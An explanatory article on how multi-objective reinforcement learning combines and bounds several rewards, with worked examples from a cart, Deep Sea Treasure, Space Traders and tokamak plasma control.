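# Reward bounding and scalarisation in multi-objective reinforcement learning

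## How several rewards become one number

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a task by trial and error. It receives a numerical score for what it does and gradually changes its behaviour to raise its total score. Most of these algorithms maximise one number, but their users nearly always want several things at once. A walking robot, for example, should move fast without draining its battery or falling over. Multi-objective reinforcement learning is the study of such problems. Much of it concerns scalarisation, which is any rule that turns several scores into a single number to maximise. A related practice, bounding, keeps the scores or their total within fixed limits, so that their size is predictable and no single event outweighs the rest.

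### A cart on a track

A motorised cart runs on a straight track, and its owner wants it to travel fast and save energy. At each short time step, the controller observes the state, which is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next (here the cart's position, speed and battery charge). It then picks an action, here the force from the motor. The rule that links states to actions is called the policy, and is usually a neural network. After each action, the controller receives a reward, a number that scores the step. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, builds the subject on these parts. Its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* states the assumption behind them, the "reward hypothesis", which is that whatever we mean by a goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of one such number.

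An episode is one run of the task, such as one trip along the track. The return is the total reward over an episode, and later rewards usually count for less in it. The discount factor, written γ, is the number between 0 and 1 by which a reward loses value with each step of delay:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward that comes 100 steps after the first counts for about 37 per cent of its undiscounted value. With γ = 0, only the next reward matters. Discounting can also keep the total finite in tasks that have no natural end. A reward of 1 at every step would add up to infinity without discounting, but adds up to 1/(1−γ) with it.

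The learner cannot know the return in advance, so many algorithms train a separate component, the critic, to predict it. In Q-learning, a classic algorithm, the critic estimates the expected return for each action in each state (*Sample-Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Off-Policy Critics*, 2019). After every step, the algorithm adds the reward just received to γ times the best estimate for the next state, and moves the old estimate part of the way towards this target. Suppose the critic predicted 50 for the cart, the step brought a reward of 0.6, and the best estimate for the next state is 60. The target is then 0.6 + 0.99 × 60 = 60, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves the prediction from 50 to 51. The controller favours the actions with the highest predictions, so every number that a designer writes into the reward affects behaviour through the critic.

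### The weighted sum

The cart's reward has two terms, which are components that each measure one thing. One term is speed and the other is energy use, which counts as negative. Together they form a reward vector, and because adding and discounting work on each component separately, the return is also a vector. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika et al., 2026) defines the general problem this way for two or more objectives. However, vectors have no complete order. A fast trip may score better than a slow one on speed but worse on energy, and an algorithm built to maximise a single number cannot rank them.

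The simplest method is the weighted sum, which multiplies each reward by a fixed weight and adds the results. It is also the most common, according to *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023). If speed has a weight of 1 and the energy penalty has a weight of w, the cart's reward is speed − w × energy.

Now suppose that a fast policy averages a speed of 1.0 and an energy use of 0.8 per step, and a slow policy averages 0.5 and 0.2. Their scores are 1.0 − 0.8w and 0.5 − 0.2w, which are equal when w is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. The weight w sets how many units of speed offset one unit of energy. The fast policy gains 0.5 more speed but uses 0.6 more energy, so it scores higher only when w is below about 0.83.

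| Policy | Speed | Energy cost | Score at w = 0.80 | Score at w = 0.85 | Score at w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.32 | −1.40 |
| Slow | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the weight from 0.80 to 0.85 halves the cart's speed and cuts its energy use by three quarters, but the best attainable score only falls from 0.36 to 0.33. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes the general case. Each policy's score is a straight line in the weights, and the best attainable score at any weight is the highest of these lines. As the weight changes, the best score therefore bends where one policy overtakes another, but it never jumps, so a designer who watches only the score will not notice that the behaviour has switched.

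Above w = 2.5, the cart's best policy is not to move. The same happens in larger systems. In *MO-Playground*, Janwani, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to trade speed against energy, and at the extreme weights they found energy-efficient policies that stay completely still. Friedman and Fontaine (2018), in *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied a problem very similar to the cart's, in which a particle on a line starts 90 units from its goal. It receives −1 for each step before arrival, and a second term penalises fuel use in proportion to acceleration. With all the weight on time, the best policy accelerates for half the distance and brakes for the other half. As fuel gains weight, a stretch of coasting appears in the middle, and with no weight on time the best policy is to stay put. The trained network came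 close to these policies, but with no weight on time it applied a small constant acceleration and never reached the goal. The particle's best policy can change gradually because the coasting stretch can lengthen gradually, whereas the cart's jumps because there is no useful policy between its two moving ones.

Gaps of that kind can cause sudden changes in behaviour, and so can retraining. Mone and colleagues point out that small changes in the weights can lead to drastically different behaviour when the system is retrained. In their experiments with a simulated one-legged hopper, two neighbouring policies had similar returns, but one lunged forward with large, abrupt movements while the other stayed upright and moved smoothly. With a simulated running robot, an observer could hardly tell neighbouring policies apart, so the size of the effect depends on the task.

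That running robot is a fair real-world counterpart to the cart. Farama's *mo-halfcheetah*, a public test task, has two reward terms, forward running and control cost, and weights of 1.0 and 0.1 turn it back into the standard single-number task. Its fifth version changed the scale of the control cost, which matters because a weight has meaning only relative to the units of its term. If the cart's energy meter switches to a unit ten times smaller, the readings grow tenfold and the same *w* penalises energy use ten times as heavily.

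Sometimes the problem itself determines the weights. The 2014 survey gives the example of a mine that yields several minerals, where each mineral's weight is its market price and the weighted sum is an amount of money. More often, someone guesses the weights. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual routine for a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant. The engineers assign a large penalty for a flood, a positive reward for power and a negative reward for each step in which farmers go short of water. They train the system, look at what it does, adjust the numbers and train again until the result seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues call this a "semi-blind manual process", and the cart example supports that description. Doubling w from 0.4 to 0.8 has no effect, because the fast policy wins at both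 values, but raising it to 0.85 makes a different policy win. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) says such effects are hard to foresee because rewards accumulate over time, are discounted and compete with one another.

Even when one reward gives acceptable results, another may give better ones. Hayes and colleagues cite two studies of a wet clutch, a part that should engage both quickly and smoothly. The first used a single hand-built reward and got a controller that worked. The second tried several ways of combining the two aims, and some of them produced better controllers than the original. Hayes and colleagues also reject the reward hypothesis as a general truth, because some preferences, such as a preference for a fair outcome among several people, cannot be expressed as a sum of rewards over time.

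### The Pareto front

We can compare the cart's options without choosing any weights. A policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The slow policy would dominate a jerky policy with the same speed of 0.5 but an energy use of 0.6, so no sensible owner would pick the jerky one, however they value energy. None of the fast, slow and standing-still policies dominates another. Their outcomes make up the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse.

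The Pareto front contains the best trade-offs that the cart and its track allow. A single reward formula requires the owner to express their priorities as weights before anyone has seen those options. If every weight is positive, a weighted sum never selects a dominated policy, but it can miss some points on the front.

The traditional reason for not computing the whole front and choosing from it is that this takes too much computation, and Mone and colleagues still give that reason. It is now somewhat weaker. Janwani and colleagues approximated the trade-offs of a simulated humanoid robot across six objectives in about two hours, where an earlier method needed five days on one graphics processor for a problem with seven. Their program trains one network that takes a set of weights as input and produces the matching policy, so the owner can change the weights after training. It still relies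 on a weighted sum, so it finds only the part of the front that weighted sums can reach.

### Where a limit can sit

A bounded reward is one that cannot leave a fixed range. Say that every step's reward lies between r_min and r_max. The best conceivable episode earns r_max at every step for ever, and since 1 + γ + γ² + … adds up to 1/(1−γ), the discounted return must lie between

r_min/(1−γ) and r_max/(1−γ).

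With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, the discounted return lies between 0 and 100. Without discounting, the maximum return is the number of steps in the episode instead of 1/(1−γ). Nearly all tasks in the Control Suite, a set of simulated robot problems in *dm_control* (2020), give a reward between 0 and 1 per step over 1,000 steps, so their scores fall between 0 and 1,000 and researchers can plot different tasks on the same axis.

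"Clipping the reward" can refer to several operations with different effects. The loosest constraint limits each term separately. If the cart's motor spikes and uses 3 units of energy in one step, a cap of 1 on the energy term makes the spike count as 1. The range of the total still depends on the weights and the number of terms. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) starts from Control Suite rewards between 0 and 1 and introduces a penalty equal to minus the summed size of all the actions, each of which can reach 1. For a body with six motors, that penalty can fall to −6, so a plain sum of the two terms would range from −6 to 1.

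A designer can instead add the terms first and then limit the combined step reward. For the same spike, with a speed of 1.0 and w = 1, the raw sum is −2. A reward floor of −1 raises this to −1, whereas capping only the energy term would have given 0. The learner can't distinguish between outcomes below the floor, so a spike of 30 units scores the same as a spike of 3. The best-known case is Atari games, whose scores differ greatly in size. Early work clipped all rewards to one range so that a single algorithm could learn many games. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) agree that this helped learning but warn that clipping can produce qualitatively different behaviour.

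Finally, a limit can apply to the return of an episode. In chess, if a win gives +1, a loss gives −1 and everything else gives 0, the undiscounted return stays between −1 and 1 however long the game lasts. A limit on every step implies some limit on the return, but the reverse is not true, because good steps can offset very bad ones in an episode with a modest return.

The order of operations matters for clipping, but not for a weighted sum. The 2014 survey proves that weighting each step's rewards and then adding them gives the same result as adding first and weighting the totals. By contrast, if two steps have rewards of 3 and −1 and the limit is ±1, clipping each step gives a total of 0, while clipping only the total gives 1. The order also matters when averaging over episodes. If half the cart's trips return 150 and half return 0, capping each trip at 100 gives an average of 50, while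 capping only the average leaves it at 75.

Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, explain when to apply the rule to each episode and when to apply it to the average over episodes. It should apply to each episode for a patient, who cares about the outcome of their own treatment, and to the average for a delivery company, which cares about its results over many trips. They also show that a learner can end up applying the rule to averages when it should apply to each episode. In their test, one action was worth 9 and another 7 when the rule was applied to each episode, but the better action's averaged vector scored only 5. A standard learner stores those averages, and at learning rates up to 0.7 all but one of the trials ended with the worse action.

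Some methods limit the critic's predictions instead of the rewards. If no return can exceed 100, a prediction of 130 must be wrong. Q-learning is prone to such errors because it takes the highest of several noisy estimates. *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds* (2023) computes upper and lower bounds on the return and clips the estimates to them. In small problems with exact updates, clipping reduced the error between successive rounds. Unlike clipping the rewards, clipping the estimates to correct bounds does not change the task.

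### What a failure does to the sum

A failure event is a state that ends an episode early because something went wrong, as when the cart runs off its track. Mathematically, the system never leaves this state and receives only zero rewards there. With w = 0.5, the fast policy earns 0.6 per step and would return 60 if it ran forever. If the cart leaves the track after 50 steps, the return is about 23.7, so the failure removes more than half of it even without an explicit penalty. A failure penalty, a negative reward given once when the failure occurs, lowers the return further. A penalty of 20 on the following step shrinks to about 12.1 after discounting and reduces the return to 11.6.

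Either the loss of future reward when an episode ends or a penalty for failure can be enough to teach a task. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a cart that must keep a hinged pole upright. In one version, the agent receives +1 for every step without failure, so the return is the number of steps survived. In another, it receives −1 at each failure and 0 otherwise, and discounting makes a late failure reduce the return less than an early one. In both versions, the agent maximises its return by keeping the pole balanced for as long as possible.

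Ending an episode on failure lowers the return only if the rewards it removes would have been positive on balance. If they would have been negative, failing early raises the return. Shifting a reward range, say from [0, 1] to [−1, 0], is therefore dangerous when episodes can end early, because subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the return of a long episode more than that of a short one. In a task that never ends, the shift is harmless because it lowers every return by 1/(1−γ) and changes no comparison between policies. The problem does not arise in the Control Suite, because its tasks have no terminal states.

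Failures also change the bounds. The formula for the range of the return assumes either that episodes never end or that zero lies between r_min and r_max. If the cart always earned between 0.2 and 1 per step, the formula would give a minimum return of 20 at γ = 0.99, but an episode that ended after three steps would return at most 3. A penalty can also widen the range. With step rewards from 0 to 1 and a single failure penalty whose size P the designer chooses, the lowest possible return is −P, which the cart would get by failing at once.

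## Grid worlds: what a weighted sum can and cannot reach

A grid world is a small simulated board on which a learner moves one square at a time. Researchers use grid worlds to study scalarisation because they can often work out the whole Pareto front in advance and then check which parts of it a method finds. The standard test is Deep Sea Treasure, in which a submarine starts in the top-left corner of a 10-by-11 grid and can move up, down, left or right. Ten treasures lie on the seabed, and the more valuable ones are farther away. The reward has two terms: the value of the treasure the submarine reaches, and −1 for each step.

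The shortest route to each treasure is a point on the Pareto front, because every larger treasure takes longer to reach. The smallest treasure is worth 1 and takes one step, while the largest is worth 124 and takes 19. If the designer scores each trip as treasure − w × steps, seven of the ten treasures score as follows.

| Treasure | Steps | Score at w = 6 | Score at w = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −5 | −6 |
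| 2 | 3 | −16 | −19 |
| 3 | 5 | −27 | −32 |
| 24 | 13 | −54 | −67 |
| 50 | 14 | −34 | −48 |
| 74 | 17 | −28 | −45 |
| 124 | 19 | 10 | −9 |

The largest treasure scores highest at w = 6 and the smallest at w = 7. They tie at a w of about 6.83, where both score about −5.8 and no other treasure scores above −18. No weight selects any of the eight treasures in between. Experimental results match this calculation. In *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé trained submarines with 11 weight settings and got only two policies, one from seven of the settings and the other from the remaining four.

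### Points in a dent

In a smaller example, three policies have returns of A = (0, 10), B = (4, 4) and C = (10, 0) on two objectives. With weights of w and 1 − w, A scores 10(1 − w) and C scores 10w, so at least one of them always scores 5 or more. B scores 4 at every weight, so a weighted sum never selects it, although neither A nor C dominates it.

On a graph with one objective on each axis, all outcomes with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Maximising the sum means sliding that line outwards until it touches the last available point. B lies below the line joining A and C, so whatever the weights, the sliding line passes B before it reaches the last point. The front of Deep Sea Treasure curves inwards along its whole length, so a weighted sum can reach only the treasures at its two ends.

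Chebyshev scalarisation can select a policy in a dent. It measures each policy against an ideal point that combines the best value of each objective, here (10, 10). It multiplies the policy's shortfall on each objective by a weight, takes the largest result as the policy's score, and selects the policy with the lowest score. With both weights at 0.5, A scores 5 because it falls short by 10 on the first objective, and C scores 5 because it falls short by 10 on the second. B falls short by 6 on both and scores 3, so it is selected. B remains the best policy as long as the first weight is between 0.375 and 0.625.

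A drawback of Chebyshev scalarisation is that it can end in a tie between a good policy and a dominated one. With equal weights, (4, 4) and (4, 5) both score 3, because only the largest shortfall counts. A weighted sum with positive weights never selects a dominated policy. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves this by showing that any policy that dominated the winner would have a higher sum.

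Van Moffaert and colleagues brought Chebyshev scalarisation into reinforcement learning. Their Q-learner keeps a separate prediction for each objective and combines the predictions only when it chooses an action. The ideal point isn't known in advance, so the learner uses the best value seen so far on each objective plus a small constant. In Deep Sea Treasure, it found 8 of the 10 best routes, while the weighted sum found 2.

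Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, got a much weaker result. They gave each of 11 weight settings 400,000 training steps, tested the policies every 1,000 steps and averaged the results over 10 trials. The weighted sum ended with 2 routes and Chebyshev scalarisation with 3. Pareto Q-learning, which learns many undominated policies at once without combining the objectives, ended with 9. It missed only the route to the treasure worth 24, which the 2013 Chebyshev learner also almost never found. A treasure worth 50 is just one step farther away.

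Part of the gap between 8 routes and 3 may come from differences in counting. The 2013 study counted six policies from one run with a single weight setting, whereas Shah and Jeewa counted only the policy each setting had when tested. They also saw both scalarised learners find good routes and lose them again as training continued. Hypervolume, a common summary score, barely reflects these differences. It measures the area that the discovered points dominate, starting from a fixed bad outcome. The weighted sum's two routes already cover 97 per cent of the maximum area because they are at the far ends of the front.

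In a second test, Four-Room, the ranking reversed. The learner collects three kinds of shape on the way to a goal, and each kind is an objective. The true front is unknown. With 64 weight settings, the weighted sum found 12 solutions and Chebyshev scalarisation found 9, according to the results table (14 and 11 in the text). The weighted sum's solutions also covered a larger hypervolume, 71 against 49. Pareto Q-learning could not run because it stores its predictions in a table and Four-Room has too many states.

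A learner may still fail to find a point in training even if its rule can select that point in principle. One reason is that Q-learning builds up its predictions step by step, but largest shortfalls do not add up over steps. Suppose the ideal is (10, 10), and a learner that has already earned (4, 0) can now add either (0, 4) or (3, 3). On its own, (3, 3) looks better, with a largest shortfall of 7 against 10. But the totals are (4, 4) for adding (0, 4) and (7, 3) for adding (3, 3), with largest shortfalls of 6 and 7, so (0, 4) is the better choice. A learner that applies the rule only to future rewards picks the wrong action.

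Researchers have since applied the method to neural networks. In *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025) built it into an actor-critic algorithm, which trains a policy and a critic together. In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a smooth version of the maximum, as does the plasma controller in the next section. They trained one network, which takes the weights as input, to divide a simulated city's resources among competing demands. They report that the smooth version handles dents better than a weighted sum does, but still performs poorly when the front also has gaps. In one problem, an objective gave no reward until production passed 5 units, and the network often wasted resources by producing too little to earn any.

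### Tossing a coin

Randomising between A and C is a strong reply to the example of A, B and C. If a fair coin is tossed before each episode, with A followed on heads and C on tails, the average return is (5, 5), which beats B on both objectives. Biasing the coin can give any other point on the straight line from A to C. If policies may randomise, the set of achievable average returns is therefore convex, meaning it contains the whole line between any two of its points. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Herman and Yu, 2023) is the main reference for this property.

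On this view the set is convex, so the weighted sum misses very little. In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine that fetches the largest treasure on eight trips out of nine and the smallest on the ninth averages 17 steps and a value of about 110. The treasure worth 74 also takes 17 steps. For each of the eight middle treasures, some mixture of these two trips does better, and a weighted sum can find both trips. But it can't choose the proportions, because at the weight where A and C tie, every mixture of them ties too.

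The reply holds only if the owner cares about averages, because each episode returns (0, 10) or (10, 0), never (5, 5). Suppose the two objectives are the incomes of two people, and the owner's utility, the number that expresses how good an outcome is, equals the smaller income. The value of the coin toss then depends on whether we apply the utility before or after averaging.

| Policy | Average return | Utility of the averages | Average utility per episode |
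|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| B | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| C | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between A and C | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |

Researchers call the first criterion the scalarised expected return and the second the expected scalarised return. The two are always equal under a weighted sum, but under other utilities either can be larger. If the owner cared about the larger income instead of the smaller, the coin toss would score 5 on the averages and 10 per episode.

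The delivery company needs the first criterion and the patient needs the second. Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks* that the second also suits a rescue robot on its only mission, or a public budget that nobody can recover once it is spent. A third option is to compare whole distributions of returns instead of averages. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) redefine the Pareto front this way in *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, and self-driving cars are one of their motivations.

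Even when only average returns matter, the weights must be chosen carefully. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that maximising the smallest average return reduces to maximising a weighted sum, with the weights found by solving an optimisation problem. In the example, the best weighted score is the larger of 10w and 10(1 − w). It is lowest at w = 0.5, where it equals 5, the best possible smallest average. These are the right weights, but A, C and the coin toss all score 5 under them, so the learner still needs a way to choose the coin toss.

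### What a single reward can express

Standard algorithms assume a Markovian reward, one that depends only on the current state and action. No such reward can rank A, C and a coin toss between them the way the utility does. The utility is the smallest average, which is 0 for A, 0 for C and 5 for the coin toss. Under any Markovian reward, the expected return of the coin toss is the average of A's return and C's return, so it can't be higher than both.

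Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove the general theorem. They treat an objective as a ranking of all possible policies. If any single Markovian reward produces the same ranking, then some weighted sum of the original rewards produces it as well. An objective that is not equivalent to a weighted sum therefore has no single Markovian reward. The result resembles a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi from 1955, in which a group's utility has to be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Skalse and Abate apply theirs to four objectives:

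- Lexicographic: rank policies by the first objective, and use the second only to break ties.
- Max-min: rank policies by their worst objective.
- Thresholds met: count how many objectives reach a set level.
- Constraint: bring one objective up to a set level, and then maximise another.

None of the four has an equivalent reward, apart from trivial cases such as a constraint that every policy already meets. No finite weight on the first objective reproduces the lexicographic rule, because for any such weight, some two mixtures of policies differ so little on the first objective and so much on the second that the weighted sum ranks them in the wrong order.

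A second theorem concerns attitudes to risk. Someone may prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. This is usually modelled with a utility curve that flattens out, so each extra unit of return adds less utility. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no new Markovian reward can make the return follow such a curve across all conceivable sequences of states and actions. A new reward can only shift and rescale the return.

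The first theorem's importance depends on its demanding definition of success. If the designer only needs one particular policy to be optimal, and that policy always takes the same action in the same state, a suitable reward always exists. We could make B optimal by rewarding B's actions and nothing else. Skalse and Abate set this weaker definition aside because learners in complex tasks rarely find the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly. Rewarding only B's actions also requires the designer to know B before training begins.

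### Remembering the rewards so far

Algorithms can still maximise a utility that no Markovian reward expresses, but the policy then needs more information. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives a two-step example. The first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability and leads to the same state either way. On the second step, the agent chooses between the same two rewards. The utility is the smaller of the two objectives' totals in each episode.

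An agent that remembers its first reward picks the other one and ends with (4, 4) every time, for a utility of 4. An agent that sees only the current state can't know which reward it is missing, so it chooses wrongly half the time and averages a utility of 2. The usual remedy is an augmented state, which adds the discounted total of the rewards so far to the observation. Tasks where nothing is random, or where rewards arrive only at the end, don't need this because each state already implies the total.

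Vamplew and Foale point out that a policy with an augmented state needs rewards for as long as it runs, because they are part of its input, whereas an ordinary policy needs them only during training. Earlier work had overlooked this. It is not a problem in a video game, but a robot may have trained in a laboratory where thermal cameras and motion-capture sensors measured its reward, and its workplace may have neither. A policy trained in a simulator has the same problem if its reward used internal variables that no real sensor can measure.

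The robot could instead carry a learned model that predicts the rewards, but it has to use the model during training too. In the two-step example, a model of the first step would predict the average, (2, 2), which doesn't show which reward actually came. A policy trained on true rewards and then given these predictions would average 2 again. Vamplew and Foale add a safe alternative that always ends at (3, 3). An agent trained with the predictions from the start learns to take it and gets 3, whereas an agent with access to the true rewards should ignore it and get 4. The best policy therefore depends on what the agent can observe after deployment.

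The critic also has to change, because the average utility can't be worked out from the average return alone. Chouaki and colleagues therefore train a critic to predict the probability of each possible combination of returns. Before each action, their algorithm adds the rewards so far to every combination, applies the utility, and averages the results. It performed better than two earlier methods on several test problems, even though those methods had twice as many training steps. In one problem, an agent gathers fish and wood, and its utility is the smaller of the number of fish and half the amount of wood, rounded down.

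This kind of critic also depends on bounds, because the designer must fix the range of each return before training. For Deep Sea Treasure, the ranges were 0 to 125 for treasure and −25 to 0 for time. With 21 points on each scale, the critic assigns a probability to each of 441 combinations for every action, and each further objective would multiply that number by 21.

### When a threshold meets chance

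When utility is calculated from average returns, memory of the current episode does not help, because the right action also depends on what happens in other episodes. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in Space Traders, a task with two decisions. A ship flies from planet A to planet B and back, and on each leg it can fly direct, take an indirect route or teleport. The faster options carry a risk of losing the ship. A safe return earns 1 on the first objective, and time counts as a penalty on the second. There are nine possible policies, and the aim is to find the fastest one that completes at least 88 per cent of missions.

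The best policy is to fly direct on the way out and indirect on the way back. A standard multi-objective Q-learner found it in 1 run out of 20. When the ship is at B, its success reward so far is 0 whichever way it came, so the learner evaluates the return leg alone. The direct route back meets the 88 per cent threshold by itself and is faster, so the learner always selects it. It must then take the slow, safe route on the way out, because two direct flights together would fail too often. The resulting policy meets the threshold but takes longer than necessary. When the experimenters gradually lowered the learning rate to steady the predictions, all 20 runs settled on this inferior policy.

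Ding and colleagues then redesigned the reward so that losing the ship gives −1. This widened the range of the first objective from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] and moved the threshold to 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. A direct flight out, which fails one time in ten, now gives an expected accumulated reward of −0.1 at B. With that information, the learner can choose the safe route home, and it found the best policy in all 20 runs. But when the direct route had one extra state, so that a loss no longer immediately followed the choice, the learner went back to the inferior policy.

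An algorithm that tracked statistics across all episodes also succeeded in all 20 runs, but failed when the experimenters swapped the travel times of the two legs. The only reliable method was to commit to one of the nine complete policies at the start of each episode and learn the average return of each. This is impractical for larger tasks, because three actions in each of ten states already give 59,049 policies.

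Thresholds also magnify small errors in the critic. With a weighted sum, an error in the score that is just large enough to change the decision lowers utility by no more than the size of the error. Now suppose that utility is the value of the second objective, minus 100 if the first does not exceed 8.8. One action is worth (10, 5) and another (8.5, 6), so their true utilities are 5 and 6 − 100 = −94. If the critic overestimates the second action's first value by 0.5, that action appears to meet the threshold and have a utility of 6. The learner then chooses it over the first action, and an error of 0.5 has lowered utility by 99. In Space Traders, a few lucky missions in a row made the learner temporarily rate two direct flights as the best policy.

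### Caps, thresholds and diminishing value

AI safety researchers use grid worlds to test agents that should stop when they have enough, or finish a job without damaging their surroundings. For example, an agent might have ten moves and need both food and water. Each move to the food patch yields 3 units of food, and each move to the spring yields 1 unit of water. The agent will behave very differently under different rules for combining the two totals.

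| Rule applied to the totals | Moves spent on food | Food | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Sum with each total capped at 5 | 2 to 5 | 6 to 15 | 8 to 5 |
| Largest possible minimum | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| At least 5 water, then as much food as possible | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| ln(1 + food) + ln(1 + water) | 5 | 15 | 5 |

The plain sum leaves the agent without water. Raising water's weight above 3 leaves it without food instead, and at exactly 3 every division of its moves scores the same. All the other rules produce a balance. The cap also bounds the utility at 10 and leaves the agent indifferent between four ways of spending its moves, so it gains nothing from hoarding. With the logarithm, each extra unit still adds utility, but less each time.

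These rules work because they apply to totals. If the designer capped each step's reward at 1 instead, every move would earn 1 and the agent could spend all ten moves on food. Taking the logarithm at each step wouldn't help either, because a visit to the food patch would earn ln 4, which is still more than the ln 2 for a visit to the spring. The agent has to know how much it already has, which again requires memory. Animals carry this information in their bodies. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that the brain values food more when the animal is hungry and drink more when it is thirsty.

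A low-impact agent should do its task while disturbing its surroundings as little as possible. Suppose a robot can save steps by walking through a vase. If the penalty is P for breaking the vase and 1 for each step, the robot breaks the vase whenever the detour is more than P steps longer. Under a lexicographic rule that puts the vase first, it never does so, however long the detour. But if every route carries some small risk to the vase, the same rule makes the robot take any number of extra steps to reduce that risk slightly. Treating all risks below a threshold as equal avoids this, but introduces the sensitivity to errors that Ding and colleagues measured.

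Researchers disagree about whether safe and capable agents need several rewards. In 2021, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in *Reward is Enough* that maximising a single number could produce every ability we associate with intelligence. They held that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk, and that solving the general problem of maximising a single reward would also solve the special cases. Their example was an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects and might eventually invent technologies or build a company to get more.

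Vamplew and colleagues accept that one number may be enough for learning facts or for imitation. They object that a weighted sum can't reach every trade-off, that no single number can represent lexicographic preferences, and that a single reward is a special case of a vector reward, with only one component. They also consider the pebble collector a warning. It resembles the thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine built to make paperclips consumes all available resources. They recommend explicit objectives for safety and ethics, which people can inspect and reweight after an incident without retraining the whole system.

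Including the totals in the state resolves part of this dispute. The designer can then set the reward at each step to the increase in utility. With a cap of 5 on food, the fifth unit adds a reward of 1 and the sixth adds nothing, and without discounting these rewards sum to exactly the capped total. A single reward is therefore enough for any utility that applies to each episode, provided that the designer knows the utility before training. A single reward could likewise stop counting pebbles after 1,000, so a limit can protect against unlimited collecting without a vector. This protection is imperfect, because an agent that is unsure of its count still expects to gain a little by collecting more. Including the totals doesn't help when the utility applies to averages, because the expected single-reward return of a coin toss between two options still can't exceed that of the better option.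 It also doesn't help an owner whose priorities change after training, because a learner that has seen only the combined reward has no record of how much each objective contributed.

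## Plasma control in tokamaks: a reward between 0 and 1 and a large penalty for failure

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine for fusion research. It heats a gas into a plasma, in which electrons have separated from nuclei, and confines the plasma with magnetic fields. The plasma must not touch the vessel walls, because it would lose heat and could damage them (DeepMind, 2022). *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici et al., 2022) describes a neural network trained to control the magnetic coils of TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. The network reads 92 magnetic and electrical measurements and sets the voltages of all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second. It learned in a simulator and then ran on the real machine without further training.

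An experiment can have simultaneous targets for the plasma's position, current and shape, all changing over time. In one test on TCV, the network had to raise the current, stretch the plasma, move it by 10 cm and return it to its starting condition. The typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in current and 0.75 cm in shape; reasonable aims for these errors would have been 5 kiloamperes and 2 cm. In another test, the network held two separate plasmas in the vessel for the full 0.2 seconds of the experiment. To switch between tasks, the researchers mainly changed the targets and adjusted the reward.

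### From errors to one score

At every control step, the simulator compares each quantity with its target. For the current, the error is the difference between the two. For the shape, a weighted formula combines the distances for 32 target points along the plasma's boundary into one error.

Each error then becomes a quality between 0 and 1. The designer chooses two reference values, called "good" and "bad". An error at or below the good value has a quality of 1, and an error equal to the bad value has a quality of 0.1. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, continued the work on TCV with a curve that amounts to this:

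quality = 2 / (1 + 19^z), with z = (error − good) / (bad − good) and a maximum of 1.

The original limits for the shape were 0.5 cm and 5 cm. With these limits, an error of 1 cm has a quality of 0.84, an error of 2.5 cm has 0.43, and an error of 10 cm has 0.004. Converting errors to qualities puts amperes and centimetres on the same scale, which removes the problem of units that affects a weighted sum. The designer still has to decide how many centimetres are as bad as how many amperes, and does so by choosing the reference values.

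The next step combines the qualities into one number. Degrave and colleagues used either a geometric mean or a formula called the smooth max. For qualities x₁, x₂ and so on, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the smooth max is

Σ wᵢ xᵢ exp(α xᵢ) / Σ wᵢ exp(α xᵢ).

This is a weighted average in which each weight is multiplied by exp(αx). If α is 0, it is the ordinary weighted mean. If α is negative, low qualities count for more, and when α is below about −5 the result is close to the worst quality. The formula therefore works as a soft minimum here, despite its name. A positive α, which Tracey and colleagues call unsuitable, would emphasise whatever the controller already does well.

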